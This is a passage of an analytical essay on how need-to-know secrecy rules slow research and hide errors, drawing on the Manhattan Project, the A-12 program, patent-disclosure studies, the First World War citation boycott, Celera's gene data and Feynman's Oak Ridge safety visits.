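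In January 1943 a party that included Harold Urey inspected the Navy's plant for the project's executive committee. They calculated that making a kilogram of bomb-grade uranium a day would take 21,800 columns, and that none could be produced before 1946. Eger Murphree, an engineer in the party, suggested that a smaller plant might replace the lower stages of the gaseous diffusion plant. The project did something close to this two years later, but at the time the committee decided against it. Its members had the Navy's figures and knew about the rival processes, so need-to-know rules cannot explain their decision. They may have been too confident that gaseous diffusion would be ready on time. By the spring of 1944 the gaseous diffusion plant was in trouble, which made a modest improvement in the feed much more valuable.

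Rivalry between the Army and the Navy also did harm. In October 1943 Groves refused the Navy's laboratory more uranium hexafluoride, and the Army relented only when someone pointed out that the Navy had developed the process for making it. The Navy's scientists also did not belong to the project, so the barrier between the services was closer to secrecy toward outsiders than to restrictions among the project's own staff.

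Still, the need-to-know rules made it harder for anyone to correct the committee's mistake. The people who understood the columns best could not find out what the other plants needed. The Naval Research Laboratory compared its columns with the electromagnetic method only as a competitor, and remarked that secrecy about the other methods made even this comparison difficult. Its scientists already had the idea of making large amounts of slightly enriched uranium, but they offered it to Chicago, which needed it less than Oak Ridge would. Oppenheimer, who was waiting for uranium, found the right use for the columns within eight weeks of asking for the reports. If Abelson had been able to talk to the designers of the electromagnetic plant in 1943, one of them might well have thought of it too. A fair guess is that the rules caused less than half of the lost month.

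### The A-12 Avenger II

The A-12 Avenger II program involved much more money and is harder to interpret. The A-12 was to be a stealth bomber that the Navy could fly from aircraft carriers. In January 1988 the Navy gave the development contract to McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics. The A-12 was a special access program from the start, according to summaries of government reports posted by The Black Vault, an online archive of declassified documents. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney canceled it on 7 January 1991, before the companies had built any aircraft.

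American stealth research was once fairly open. War on the Rocks recounts that Northrop's work on using diffraction theory to reduce an aircraft's radar return was unclassified, and that the Air Force made it available to Northrop's competitor Lockheed. From 1977 the government guarded the subject closely. When the Navy's contractors designed the A-12, the most relevant experience was in secret Air Force programs, chiefly Northrop's B-2 bomber and the F-117A from Lockheed's Skunk Works.

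After the cancellation, the contractors sued. They argued, according to 19FortyFive's *The U.S. Navy’s ‘Flying Dorito’ A-12 Avenger II Jet Didn’t Just Fail*, that the government had withheld its "superior knowledge" of stealth, meaning vital information that it had and they lacked. The government responded by invoking the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of court to protect national security. In its 2011 opinion, quoted by Daily Kos, the Supreme Court noted that the government kept claiming the privilege even after giving the companies access to information about the B-2 and the F-117A, and took this as a sign that there were other secret stealth programs. No court ever decided whether the missing knowledge would have saved the aircraft, because hearing the evidence would have exposed the secrets.

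The program had many other troubles. FAS reports that each aircraft weighed more than 30 tons, 30 percent over the specification and close to the limit for a carrier. The radar was too complex, the advanced electronics were late, and the Navy changed its requirements late in the design. According to the chronology that The Black Vault summarizes, the problems came out suddenly. Cheney testified in April 1990 about the results of a review of major aircraft programs, and the contractors disclosed only afterwards that the first flight would slip significantly and that the overrun was more than they could absorb.

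Engineers who had already built a stealth aircraft might have warned the A-12's designers about the excess weight, which was partly a problem with composite materials. They could have done little about the Navy's late changes, and probably not much about the radar. An anonymous contributor to the forum thread *A-12 Avenger Scenario(s)* argues that wind tunnel data from the B-2 would have been no use because the A-12's shape was so different, and that Northrop owned most of the B-2's development data. If the second claim is true, the barrier was largely commercial, and looser classification would not have removed it.

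Secrecy may have done more harm before the contract was signed. A rival team that included Northrop surprised observers by never submitting a final bid for the fixed-price contract. Perhaps the engineers who knew most about stealth saw that nobody could build the aircraft at an acceptable price. If so, secrecy helped give the contract to companies that knew too little about stealth to refuse it.

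The government had paid McDonnell Douglas about $1.4 billion and General Dynamics about $1.3 billion for full-scale development, and it demanded $1.35 billion back. In 2014 the Navy settled for $200 million each from General Dynamics and Boeing, which had merged with McDonnell Douglas. Leaving aside interest and legal fees, the United States therefore spent about $2.3 billion and got no aircraft. Need-to-know rules may have caused much of that loss or very little of it, and the documents needed to find out are presumably still classified.

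### What happened when patents came out sooner

Individual cases like these can always be argued either way. Patents provide hundreds of thousands of cases, although they concern secrecy between firms. Before November 2000, the United States kept a patent application secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. The American Inventor's Protection Act then required the patent office to publish most new applications 18 months after filing. Congress was concerned that American researchers wasted money on duplicate research because they could not find out what their foreign competitors were working on until a US patent came out.

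Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, treated the change as a natural experiment. They matched 316,563 American patents filed between 1998 and 2003 with their European "twins", applications for the same inventions at the European Patent Office. Europe had always published applications after 18 months, so the new law changed the timing for only the American patent in each pair. If American patents changed after November 2000 and their twins did not, the law was the likely cause.

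To measure overlap, Hegde and colleagues compared each patent's technical classification with those of patents that other owners filed in the same field 19 to 36 months later. Overlap fell by 2.1 percent among the most similar patents, at the 95th percentile, but rose by 12 percent at the median. Inventors seem to have kept further away from their closest rivals' work while borrowing more from moderately similar work. Other inventors also cited the American patents 14.7 percent more over the following ten years. In a separate before-and-after comparison, they found that applicants abandoned up to 5.2 percent fewer applications, as one would expect if fewer applicants discovered too late that someone else had already invented the same thing.

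The fall of 2.1 percent is small but probably an underestimate. The European twin was already public, so a diligent American competitor could have read about the invention there. The law also brought publication forward by only about two years on average, or a year and a half in the journal version of *Patent Publication and Innovation* (2023). Borrowing also increased in general, which made all patents more similar, including the closest ones, and would hide part of the fall in duplication.

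Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues (2020), in *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication*, measured the same law's effect more directly by counting how often patent examiners objected to a later application because an earlier patent already covered the idea or made it obvious. In one test they compared patents filed within a month on either side of the deadline, when little else could have changed. Across three methods, earlier publication reduced this duplication by 2.9 to 14.3 percent.

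Both measures capture duplicated patents rather than duplicated work. A lawyer who reads a rival's application can write narrower claims without any change in the laboratory's research, and the law would then appear to have prevented duplicate work that still took place. Companies could also opt out of early publication if they gave up foreign protection, and the 8.6 percent of successful applicants that did so may have had the most valuable secrets.

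The result is even harder to apply to need-to-know rules inside a laboratory. Hegde and colleagues assumed that knowledge already flowed freely within a firm. As a check, they looked at whether companies cited their own earlier patents more after the law, and found no systematic increase. The check makes sense for a study of patents, but need-to-know rules would break its assumption. The figures still suggest a rough scale. If a fifth of a field's research repeats other work, and earlier publication prevents a tenth of that repetition, the field saves 2 percent of its effort. The loss from internal restrictions could be larger, because colleagues in one laboratory tend to work on more similar problems than rival firms do, and because a compartment does not open automatically after 18 months. It could also be smaller, because colleagues, unlike rival firms, share a manager.

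### Duplication as insurance

It sometimes makes sense to pay several groups to do the same job. In 1943 the Naval Research Laboratory considered every method of separating uranium isotopes to be still at the laboratory stage, and doubted that any responsible engineer would have recommended going straight to factory production in peacetime. With the war on and nobody able to say which method would work, backing several was prudent. If four methods each have an even chance of success and fail independently, there is a 94 percent chance that at least one will work.

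The Manhattan Project funded the centrifuge, which spins uranium gas to separate the isotopes, as insurance. Reed, in *Centrifugation and the Manhattan Project*, found that the work went further than most people realize. By early 1944 the engineers had tested a full-scale prototype at close to production speed and drawn up plans for factories. The Nuclear Museum is more critical of the machines, which used huge amounts of energy and broke down after short runs. The Army dropped the method in January 1944, and it contributed nothing to the wartime bombs. Still, the money bought protection against the failure of the other methods, whereas repeating a test of the same coating in the jet engine laboratory protects only against a botched first test.

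The insurance argument justifies giving several groups different methods, but not hiding their results from each other. Four groups that read each other's reports still have four chances of success, and they can solve each shared problem once instead of four times. For example, three of the uranium methods needed large amounts of uranium hexafluoride, which hardly anyone could make in 1940. Abelson worked out how to produce it in quantity, the Navy supplied it to researchers at Columbia and elsewhere, and commercial producers adopted the process.

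Shared results can weaken the insurance if everyone abandons their own method for whichever one is ahead. For example, if the Army had controlled the Navy's thermal diffusion work in January 1943, the committee that rejected the method would probably have shut the work down, and there would have been no plant in Philadelphia to copy in the summer of 1944. But the Navy's columns survived because they had a separate budget and chain of command. The Navy's scientists would have been at least as well protected if they had received Chicago's results, which they had been asking for.

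From March 1945 the project ran its three remaining methods in series, so it did not have to choose among them. Thermal diffusion raised the uranium-235 content to 0.89 percent, gaseous diffusion raised it to about 23 percent, and the electromagnetic plant raised it to about 89 percent. To arrange this, the planners had to know what each plant could produce and what the next one could use.

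## Ideas that are never combined

The uranium plants at Oak Ridge came to be run in series because a few people could see what each plant produced and what the next one needed. If nobody can see both halves of an idea, it may never occur to anyone, and there will be no record of the loss. We can still calculate the odds of such a loss in a simple model, and study events that cut some researchers off from knowledge while similar researchers kept their access.

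### Why the pieces lie apart

The gene-editing technology CRISPR combined ideas from distant fields. According to Esposito (2026), in *Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation*, American scientists did the foundational work, helped by large investments in cataloging genomes. Many of the concepts came from Spain, France and the Netherlands, where scientists had studied salt-loving bacteria and tried to make yogurt cultures last longer. Researchers and investors around San Francisco and Boston then turned the results into patented technology. A security officer drawing up a need-to-know list for gene editing would probably have left out the scientists working on yogurt.

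As knowledge grows, it also tends to be divided among more people. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) cites earlier research that found that scientists have to train for longer to reach the frontier, and that they work in larger teams. It also cites evidence that papers with "atypical combinations" of references are more likely to become hits. Better scientists may read more widely, so the unusual combinations may not be what makes these papers succeed. But researchers in a mature field have probably tried most of the obvious combinations already.

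*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) argues that it may be extremely difficult to predict what an early idea will be good for, and that different people will see different uses for it. A need-to-know list reflects only the uses that one person has thought of.

### The odds of a combination

The imaginary jet engine laboratory has four engineering teams. Suppose that a better turbine blade depends on two facts, and that each fact is equally likely to be with any of the teams. Whichever team has one of them, there is a one in four chance that it also has the other. If the idea needs a third fact, the chance that the same team has that one too is again one in four, so the chance that one team has all three is one in sixteen. In general, if an idea needs m pieces spread at random over k equal compartments:

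chance that one compartment holds every piece = k^(1 − m)

With four compartments, the chance that all the pieces of an idea are in the same one is 25 percent for a two-piece idea and about 6 percent for a three-piece idea. With ten compartments, the chances drop to 10 percent and 1 percent. Compartments therefore do the most harm to ideas that draw on many sources.

These odds improve quickly if the compartments overlap, although a spy can then take more.

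| Arrangement of the four compartments | Chance that someone can see both pieces of a two-piece idea | Chance that someone can see all three pieces of a three-piece idea | Most that one spy can take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed from each other | 25% | 6% | 25% of the facts |
| Sealed, except that one engineer may read two of them | 38% | 16% | 50% |
| Each fact known in two compartments, chosen at random | 83% | 47% | 50% |
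| Sealed, except that a chief engineer may read everything | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The third row is probably the most realistic for a laboratory whose engineers trained together or have moved between teams. Two people who can each see half the facts are much more likely to make a connection than two people who can each see a quarter.

The model assumes that the pieces of an idea are scattered at random. In practice, managers draw compartments around problems, which puts related facts together, so the odds for routine improvements are better than the formula suggests. The formula is a closer guide for ideas that surprise everyone, because nobody could have known to group their pieces.

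Managers can also carry ideas between teams, as Groves meant to do. But the chief engineer in the last row only has the opportunity to make the connection, and may miss it. If the chief engineer spots half of the combinations that the teams cannot see, the chance of finding an idea is about 63 percent with two pieces and 53 percent with three. These figures assume that a team never overlooks a combination in its own files. In practice teams overlook many, and so would the staff of a completely open laboratory.

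Blocking two-piece ideas slows a project only to the extent that its progress depends on them. Suppose that a tenth of a project's progress would have come from two-piece ideas, and that sealed compartments block three quarters of them. The project loses 7.5 percent of its progress, for a slowdown factor of about 1.08. The loss is smaller if someone later rediscovers the missing piece.

### Science cut in two by the First World War

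War in 1914 split the scientific world into an Allied camp and a Central camp led by Germany. Foreign journals arrived very late, and organizers canceled international conferences or held them for one side only. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their colleagues from the Central countries to punish them for their part in it. The Allies gave up a great deal, since German scientists had received more than 40 percent of the prewar Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry.

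Iaria and colleagues collected the papers that 160 leading journals published between 1900 and 1930. After World War I began in 1914, the share of citations to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85 percent. Most scientists had probably not seen this research. If they had read it and refused to cite it out of patriotism, citations to the enemy's prewar papers would probably have fallen disproportionately too, but they did not.

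Iaria and colleagues compared scientists in fields that had relied on the best research from the other camp, such as American biochemists, with scientists in fields that had relied on the best research from home, such as American biologists. Both of these American groups lived through the same war in the same country, yet the estimates imply that the biochemists' output of papers fell by about 30 percent relative to the biologists'. Scientists who depended on foreign research also produced less work that earned Nobel nominations and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. They had not died in greater numbers than other scientists, and the general fall in papers held when Iaria and colleagues left out chemists, who had done the most weapons work.

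If the number of papers measures progress, a 30 percent fall means that research slowed by a factor of about 1.4. That is a large effect, but the barrier was also drastic, because it cut whole fields off from some of the world's best scientists for years. A turbine engineer who isn't allowed to read the combustor files can still read every journal.

The loss was very uneven. Scientists who had relied on the top 1 percent of research suffered at least twice as much as those who had relied on the top 3 or 5 percent. In absolute terms, output fell 5 to 15 times more among scientists with above-median productivity than among the rest. A laboratory might therefore avoid much of this loss by letting its few best researchers see everything and circulating its few best results. Compton proposed something close to this for the Manhattan Project in 1942. But those are also the people and results that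 a foreign intelligence service would most like to reach.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

In July 1940 Congress let the US patent office order inventors to keep their applications secret. Once it issued an order, the office stopped examining the application, the applicant could not appeal, and from 1941 anyone who disclosed the invention risked two years in prison. The office issued more than 11,000 of these orders, on inventions ranging from radar to synthetic materials, and lifted nearly all of them on 30 November 1945. An application filed in 1940 could therefore stay secret for five years, and one filed in the spring of 1945 for a few months.

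Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this difference to measure how secrecy affected later inventions. Gross measured the gap between secret and public patents from the same field and year, and looked at how it changed with the length of secrecy. A direct comparison of secret and public patents would have been misleading because officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy. For applicants who were not contractors to the government's wartime research office, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to attract a later citation than those filed in 1940. Thousands of other patents that officials considered for secrecy but left public showed no such pattern.

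The gap came from patents that other inventors filed three or four years after the original, and it faded for later ones. Gross concludes that a generation of follow-on inventions went missing, but that people did not permanently forget the secret inventions. A delay of a few years may not matter much to an economy over half a century, but it would matter a great deal to a company whose lead over its rivals is shorter than the delay.

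Secrecy had no detectable effect on later citations to inventions by the research office's own contractors. These contractors could ask permission to disclose a secret invention to people they vouched for, especially military suppliers. This suggests that an access list hinders research much less when people have a practical way to extend it. But the contractors also had the government as a customer and a place in the war effort, so the option to request exceptions may not fully explain the result.

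The orders also showed no effect on citations from a company's later patents to its own secret ones. One would expect this from rules that strictly kept inventions from outsiders but let a company's engineers build on what their colleagues had invented.

The 15 percent measures more than lost information. A secrecy order also withheld the patent and could keep a product off the market. Gross searched DuPont's product catalogs for chemical terms that first appeared in wartime patents, and found almost none of those from secret patents in the 1944 and 1946 editions. Some inventors may have failed to build on a secret invention because they could not buy it. Patent examiners also made most citations at that time, so a citation shows that two inventions were closely related, even if the later inventor never read the earlier patent.

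The orders seem to have protected the secrets. Until 1945, new technical terms from secret patents appeared in books and other patents no more often than other new terms did. Their use jumped that year.

### Genes and mice

Even mild restrictions can put people off. In 2001 the company Celera published a draft of the human genome while the public Human Genome Project was still finishing its own. For 1,682 genes, Celera had the only sequence. Anyone could look at the data after agreeing not to redistribute or commercialize it, and academics could use it freely for noncommercial research. A company that wanted to sell a product based on it had to negotiate a license. The restrictions on each gene ended once the public project had sequenced it too, and by 2003 the project had sequenced all 1,682.

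Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, followed Celera's genes until 2009. By then, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in 2001. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests for 3 percent of Celera's genes and 5.4 percent of the others. Part of the difference arose because the public project had started with genes that already looked medically important. After allowing for this, Williams estimated the reduction in research and product development at 20 to 30 percent.

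A comparison among Celera's own genes is more revealing. The public project sequenced some of them in 2002 and the rest in 2003, and nothing known about the genes beforehand predicted which would come first. The two groups were soon the subject of similar numbers of new papers each year. But scientists still knew less about how the later group affects health and other traits, and the data are consistent with one extra year of restriction causing a permanent loss of one year of research.

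Williams suggests that bargaining was the problem. Celera's scientists could not think of every use for a gene, and Celera did not know what it would cost another company to develop a given use. Need-to-know rules create a similar problem, because an engineer has to justify needing a file before reading it.

But ordinary gene patents seem to have done little harm. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones and found that, on average, the patents had no important effect on later research or commercial investment. The two restrictions may have had different effects because a patent leaves the information open for anyone to read, while users of Celera's data had to accept a contract first. This is a reason not to assume that every restriction reduces later work by 20 or 30 percent.

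Murray and colleagues used research mice to test the opposite change, from restriction to openness. DuPont controlled patents on two methods of engineering mice, Cre-lox and Onco, and limited what academics could do with the animals. In the late 1990s it signed agreements with the US National Institutes of Health that gave academics a free license and let a nonprofit laboratory distribute the mice. Murray and colleagues studied more than 2,000 scientific papers that each introduced a particular mouse. The agreements covered about a tenth of these mice, and the others served as a comparison.

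According to Williams, an earlier version of the study found that citations to the affected papers rose by 20 to 40 percent relative to the others. Most of the new citations came from researchers or institutions that had not cited work on that mouse before, and the new work appeared in a wider range of journals. The American Economic Association's *Openness agreements led to a burst of novel research* charts how often citing papers introduced new keywords. This rate usually falls as a mouse paper ages, because later researchers cover similar ground, but for Cre-lox and Onco mice it rose again once access improved.

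The study of engineered mice is the best evidence that barriers prevent combinations. Most of the researchers who found new uses for the mice had not worked with them before, so nobody would have put them on an access list. In the published version, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) also found that scientists did not create fewer new engineered mice after access opened up, which addresses the fear that openness removes the incentive to create anything. But the researchers who found new uses could already read about the mice. They had lacked the animals or permission to use them freely, so the study measures the value of being able to try an idea more than the value of hearing about it.

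Patent libraries come closer to isolating the value of information because, before the internet, a new library made patents easier for local inventors to read without changing anyone's legal right to use them. Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2021) found that local inventors patented more after a library opened. This fits with the rise in citations when American patents began to be published earlier. Gross notes that some legal scholars remain skeptical, because much of the content of patents is available elsewhere and lawyers write them to disclose as little as possible.

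### A simulated closed border

In a simulation published in May 2026, Esposito estimated what would happen if scientific knowledge could no longer cross the American border easily. Esposito started with 360,419 papers that acknowledged funding from the US National Science Foundation and traced the shortest chain of citations from each to a patent. The typical chain has three steps and takes about eight years. Scientists outside the United States wrote 56 percent of the papers in the middle of the chains, although Americans produced most of the starting papers and most of the patents.

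The simulation deletes citations that cross the border and lets each broken chain reconnect by the shortest remaining route. It measures productivity as the number of chains that end in an American patent for each American paper in the middle of those chains. Deleting half of the cross-border citations reduces the number of chains that end in American patents by 11 percent and productivity by 9 percent. Deleting all of them reduces the number of chains by 16 percent and productivity by 50 percent.

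The 50 percent figure is weak evidence about missed combinations. In the complete cutoff, every paper in the middle of a chain that ends in an American patent has to be American. Today about 55 percent of the papers in the middle of those chains are. If the chains otherwise stayed the same, Americans would have to do the work that foreigners now do, and that alone would lower measured productivity by about 45 percent. Internal walls don't remove any researchers, so this part of the loss doesn't apply to them.

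The results for partial restrictions are more useful. A network with many routes can lose half of its links across a boundary and still work fairly well, because most ideas can still cross by another route. The simulation may exaggerate this resilience because it assumes that a paper on the new route can replace the one on the old route, but it also leaves out the new papers that real scientists would write to fill gaps. A company's secret results have far fewer alternative routes than published science does.

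### How much scientists already withhold

The open groups in these comparisons were never completely open. ScienceBlog's *Studies examine withholding of scientific data among researchers, trainees* (2006) reports two surveys from Massachusetts General Hospital. In a survey of more than 1,800 life scientists at leading American universities, 44 percent of geneticists and 32 percent of the others admitted withholding information in some way, such as leaving it out of a paper or avoiding it in conversation. The other survey covered more than 1,000 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. A quarter had asked for data, materials or programs and been refused, but only 8 percent said they had refused anyone.

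About half of these trainees said that withholding had harmed their own research or their group's progress. Some had abandoned a line of research, and others could not confirm a published result. The trainees could report harm only from refusals they knew about.

Academics mostly withhold results to protect their careers. In an earlier survey of geneticists, described in American Scientist's *Sharing in Science* (2002), 67 percent of those who had withheld results called protecting their own ability to publish very important, while 21 percent said the same of honoring agreements with industry sponsors. They had some reason to worry, since 35 percent of geneticists who had shared unpublished results said that someone had beaten them to publication. But 41 percent of those who had shared said that it let them do research they couldn't otherwise have done, and more than half said it had led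 to new collaborations and publications.

Scientists also share selectively. *How to Share "A Really Good Secret"*, based on interviews and oral histories from biotechnology and digital audio, describes how researchers confide in people they trust, leave out part of a result, wait before disclosing it, or patent it first. A scientist who does this can decide to share more as soon as a conversation seems promising, while one under a need-to-know rule may have to end the conversation and apply for permission.

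Working with a company can increase what an academic scientist publishes, even though companies often ask their academic partners to delay or withhold results. In *When Collaboration Bridges Institutions*, Bikard, Vakili and Teodoridis (2019) studied 33 discoveries that two or three teams had each made at about the same time, so the teams started from the same scientific opportunity. For each discovery, at least one academic team had worked with a company and at least one had not. The academics with a company partner went on to produce 50 percent more follow-up papers, weighted by citations, and fewer patents than those without one.

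Bikard and colleagues explain this by specialization, since the company could pursue the product while the academics pursued the science. The effect came mainly from discoveries with high commercial potential and from partnerships with established firms. The teams did not form at random, and 33 discoveries is a small sample, but the academics with company partners had previously published slightly less than the others, so they do not seem to have started out more prolific. The finding suggests that the benefits of dividing labor can outweigh the loss of openness. It doesn't show that secrecy helped, because these academics gained a collaborator outside academia, and need-to-know rules make outside collaborators harder to find.

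### From the outer fence to internal walls

All of these natural experiments concern barriers between countries, companies or independent scientists. *Managing the Flow of Technology* (1977) provides some evidence on how far the results apply to colleagues. Its author, Thomas Allen, who studied communication in engineering laboratories at MIT, compared teams from different organizations that were working on the same technical problem. The teams with better solutions had made more use of colleagues elsewhere in their own organization, while teams that relied heavily on outside sources tended to have worse solutions. Allen thought this was because colleagues share a vocabulary and understand the local problem, whereas an outsider needs a long explanation and may still misunderstand it.

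Teams may have turned to outsiders because they were already struggling, so the comparison does not prove that outside advice did harm. But if Allen was right about colleagues, blocking a conversation inside a laboratory does more harm than blocking one with an outsider, and the natural experiments would understate the harm from internal restrictions.

Allen's best-known result, however, is that the chance that two engineers discuss technical matters in a given week falls steeply with the distance between their desks. Beyond about 50 meters, it is so low that further distance hardly matters. Most of the 2,400 pairs of engineers whom team boundaries would separate in the jet engine laboratory would therefore seldom have talked anyway, unless they sat close together. Need-to-know rules block many more conversations when they separate people who share an office than when they separate people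 in distant buildings.

The few conversations that cross a building often involve the same people. Allen called them gatekeepers. They are engineers who read more than their colleagues, know more people outside their group, and pass on what they learn. They resemble the engineer in the second row of the table of odds, who may read two compartments. An access list based only on current tasks would probably leave them out, since their assigned work does not require what they know. Giving them wider access would preserve much of the flow of ideas, but it would also leave a few people able to betray a lot.

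An organization can also ease the barriers between its teams in ways that rival firms can't. Colleagues have no patents to enforce against each other, and a manager can move an engineer from one team to another. But rival firms' secrets tend to come out eventually, through patents, products or independent rediscovery, whereas a result inside a compartment may stay there until the project ends.

The percentages also measure different things. The estimates for genes, mice and wartime patents measure how much less people built on the restricted item. A scientist who avoids Celera's genes can work on other genes, so research as a whole falls by less than 20 or 30 percent. Among the natural experiments, only the First World War study measured a fall in everything the affected scientists published in leading journals. Its slowdown factor of 1.4 is therefore the easiest to apply to a project. It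 seems too high for ordinary internal restrictions, because it reflects the loss of access to much of the world's best research. It could still be about right for a researcher whose work depends mainly on other teams' unpublished results, if the rules cut off access to nearly all of those results.

| Restriction | Measured effect | Closest equivalent inside a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists cut off from the enemy camp after 1914 (Iaria and colleagues) | About 30% fewer papers by American biochemists, relative to biologists | Sealing a team off from the results it most depends on |
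| Wartime secrecy orders on patents (Gross) | Patents with short secrecy nearly 15% more likely to attract citations than those with long secrecy; no detectable effect for war contractors | Compartments, with and without a practical way to request exceptions |
| Celera's contract on gene data (Williams) | 20 to 30% less follow-on research and product development | Letting people read a file but requiring approval to use it |
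| Gene patents (Sampat and Williams) | No important effect on average | None, since everyone may read the information |
| Easier access to engineered mice (Murray and colleagues) | 20 to 40% more citations | Opening a team's tools to the whole laboratory |
| Simulated loss of half of all citations across the US border (Esposito) | 9% lower productivity | Partial walls with many ways around them |

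## Errors that stay hidden

A mistake in research stays hidden until someone who can recognize it looks at the work. Need-to-know rules let fewer people look, and they tend to exclude people from neighboring fields, who may find the mistake obvious.

### The odds of catching a mistake

An engineer in the imaginary jet engine laboratory miscalculates how far the turbine blades stretch at full heat. Each colleague who reads the calculation has a 10 percent chance of noticing. If n colleagues read it and judge it independently:

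chance that someone notices = 1 − 0.9^n

The chance that at least one reader catches the mistake is about 88 percent with 20 readers and about 27 percent with 3. If the engineer's work contains ten such mistakes, about one will go unnoticed with 20 readers and about seven with 3.

Mistakes that survive waste time because other people build on them. The table is based on the assumption that readers return to the calculation every month and have a fresh chance of noticing a mistake each time.

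| Who reads the calculation | Chance that someone notices in a given month | Average months until someone notices |
|---|---|---|
| 20 colleagues, each with a 10% chance | 88% | 1.1 |
| 3 colleagues, each with a 10% chance | 27% | 3.7 |
| The same 3 and a specialist with a 50% chance | 64% | 1.6 |
| 3 specialists, each with a 50% chance | 88% | 1.1 |
| 20 colleagues who think so alike that either all of them notice or none does | 10% | 10 |

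Three specialists find errors as well as 20 ordinary colleagues do, so a short access list need not leave more errors undetected. But whoever writes the list has to know in advance what kind of mistake to expect. Long lists can fail too, since 20 engineers who all learned the same wrong assumption are no more likely than one to notice it.

A reader who spots the mistake also has to report it. If readers do so only half the time, because they are unsure or don't want to offend anyone, the chance that someone reports it in the first month is 64 percent with 20 readers and 14 percent with 3.

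### Enriched uranium at Oak Ridge

The Manhattan Project's need-to-know rules hid a potentially fatal mistake at Oak Ridge, according to Richard Feynman's *Los Alamos From Below*. Feynman was then a young group leader in the theoretical division at Los Alamos. The Oak Ridge staff were learning to purify enriched uranium and to measure how much uranium-235 it contained. Los Alamos sent instructions, but the staff kept getting the measurements wrong. Emilio Segrè, a physicist at Los Alamos, insisted on going to see their work. The Army objected that its policy was to keep all of Los Alamos's information in one place, but eventually agreed to the visit.

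Walking through the plant, Segrè saw workers wheeling a tank of green liquid, uranium nitrate dissolved in water. He asked whether they would handle it the same way once it was enriched. When they said they would, he asked, "Won't it explode?"

The Army had considered the danger. Its officers knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needed and that the plant would never hold that much. They did not know that water slows neutrons and that slow neutrons are far better at splitting uranium-235. A chain reaction in a solution therefore needs much less uranium (Feynman said less than a tenth as much, then corrected this to a hundredth). Such a reaction would not have destroyed the town, but the radiation could have killed people nearby.

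Segrè found the hazard by luck, on a visit to Oak Ridge about the measurements. The staff there didn't know enough to ask about slow neutrons, and nobody at Los Alamos had seen how the plant stored its uranium, so neither side would have known to ask for the other's information.

Oppenheimer telegraphed Segrè to survey the whole plant while two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much uranium could safely collect in one place. Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge and found conditions worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed boxes stacked in one room but missed more on the other side of the wall.

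Oppenheimer had named the technically able people who had to attend Feynman's briefing. But a lieutenant passed on a colonel's instruction to tell them only what to do, not how neutrons behave. Feynman replied that the staff could not follow the rules without understanding them. He then said, in a sentence Oppenheimer had given him for emergencies, that Los Alamos "cannot accept the responsibility" for the plant's safety unless the plant's staff were fully informed. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed, although Feynman still had an escort everywhere he went.

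Feynman explained that slow neutrons are more effective than fast ones, that cadmium absorbs neutrons, and that the staff had to keep the uranium spread out. All of this was elementary at Los Alamos. The staff then set up groups to make their own calculations and began to redesign the plant. The colonel's original plan might have worked for the tanks and boxes Feynman saw, but it would have been much less useful for equipment not yet designed.

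When Feynman returned a few months later to check the new design, he could not read the blueprints. He pointed to a symbol to find out what it meant and asked what would happen if that valve got stuck. The plant was supposed to stay safe if any single valve stuck, but the engineers traced the pipes and found a problem. Feynman called this sensational luck, but his question made the engineers check something they had believed was settled, and outsiders often help in this way. On an earlier trip to Chicago, his suggestion let one group solve in half an hour a problem it had worked on for three months.

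Feynman told these stories long afterwards, as a performer, and he usually comes out well in them. Other sources support parts of his account. *Searching for a response* (2019), a paper on his wartime work, also reports that Oppenheimer sent him to Oak Ridge to prevent nuclear accidents. Officials gave workers at the electromagnetic plant a cover story, which fits his description of how little the staff knew.

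Dixon Callihan, who studied these hazards at Oak Ridge, gives a more favorable account of the designers in a letter published in *Comments on the "Weinberg" Issue*. He was confident that the designers of the gaseous diffusion plant had recognized the danger early and provided for it "within the limits of available knowledge". Both accounts may be right, since Feynman was mostly describing the chemical handling of uranium solutions, which fits the electromagnetic plant better. The Army had also set some of the limits on available knowledge.

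Feynman's claim that the plant "would have blown up" without the visits is probably too strong. Oak Ridge had only tiny amounts of enriched uranium when Segrè arrived, so someone else might have noticed the problem before enough had collected to be dangerous. But an accident could have closed part of a plant that the bomb's timetable depended on, and the information that prevented it was of little use to a spy.

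### The X-ray laser

At Oak Ridge, people changed course as soon as someone recognized the mistake. The 1980s dispute over the X-ray laser was harder to settle because the critics and their managers disagreed about whether there was a mistake. The laser was part of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defense program. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, hoped to focus the energy of a nuclear explosion into a beam that could destroy enemy missiles. In December 1983 they tested a design called Excalibur underground. Hoke's *Secret Science In Cold War's Aftermath* reports that the test achieved its immediate aims but led to controversy.

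*Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reconstructs the dispute. On 22 December 1983 Edward Teller, by then the laboratory's most famous scientist, wrote to the President's science adviser, George Keyworth, that three measured quantities were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. Within six days Roy Woodruff, the associate director in charge of nuclear design, drafted a correction. He wanted to describe the agreement as only qualitative and say that many questions about the physics remained open. The laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that Woodruff not send the letter, arguing that Keyworth was a physicist and knew Teller to be a "technical optimist".

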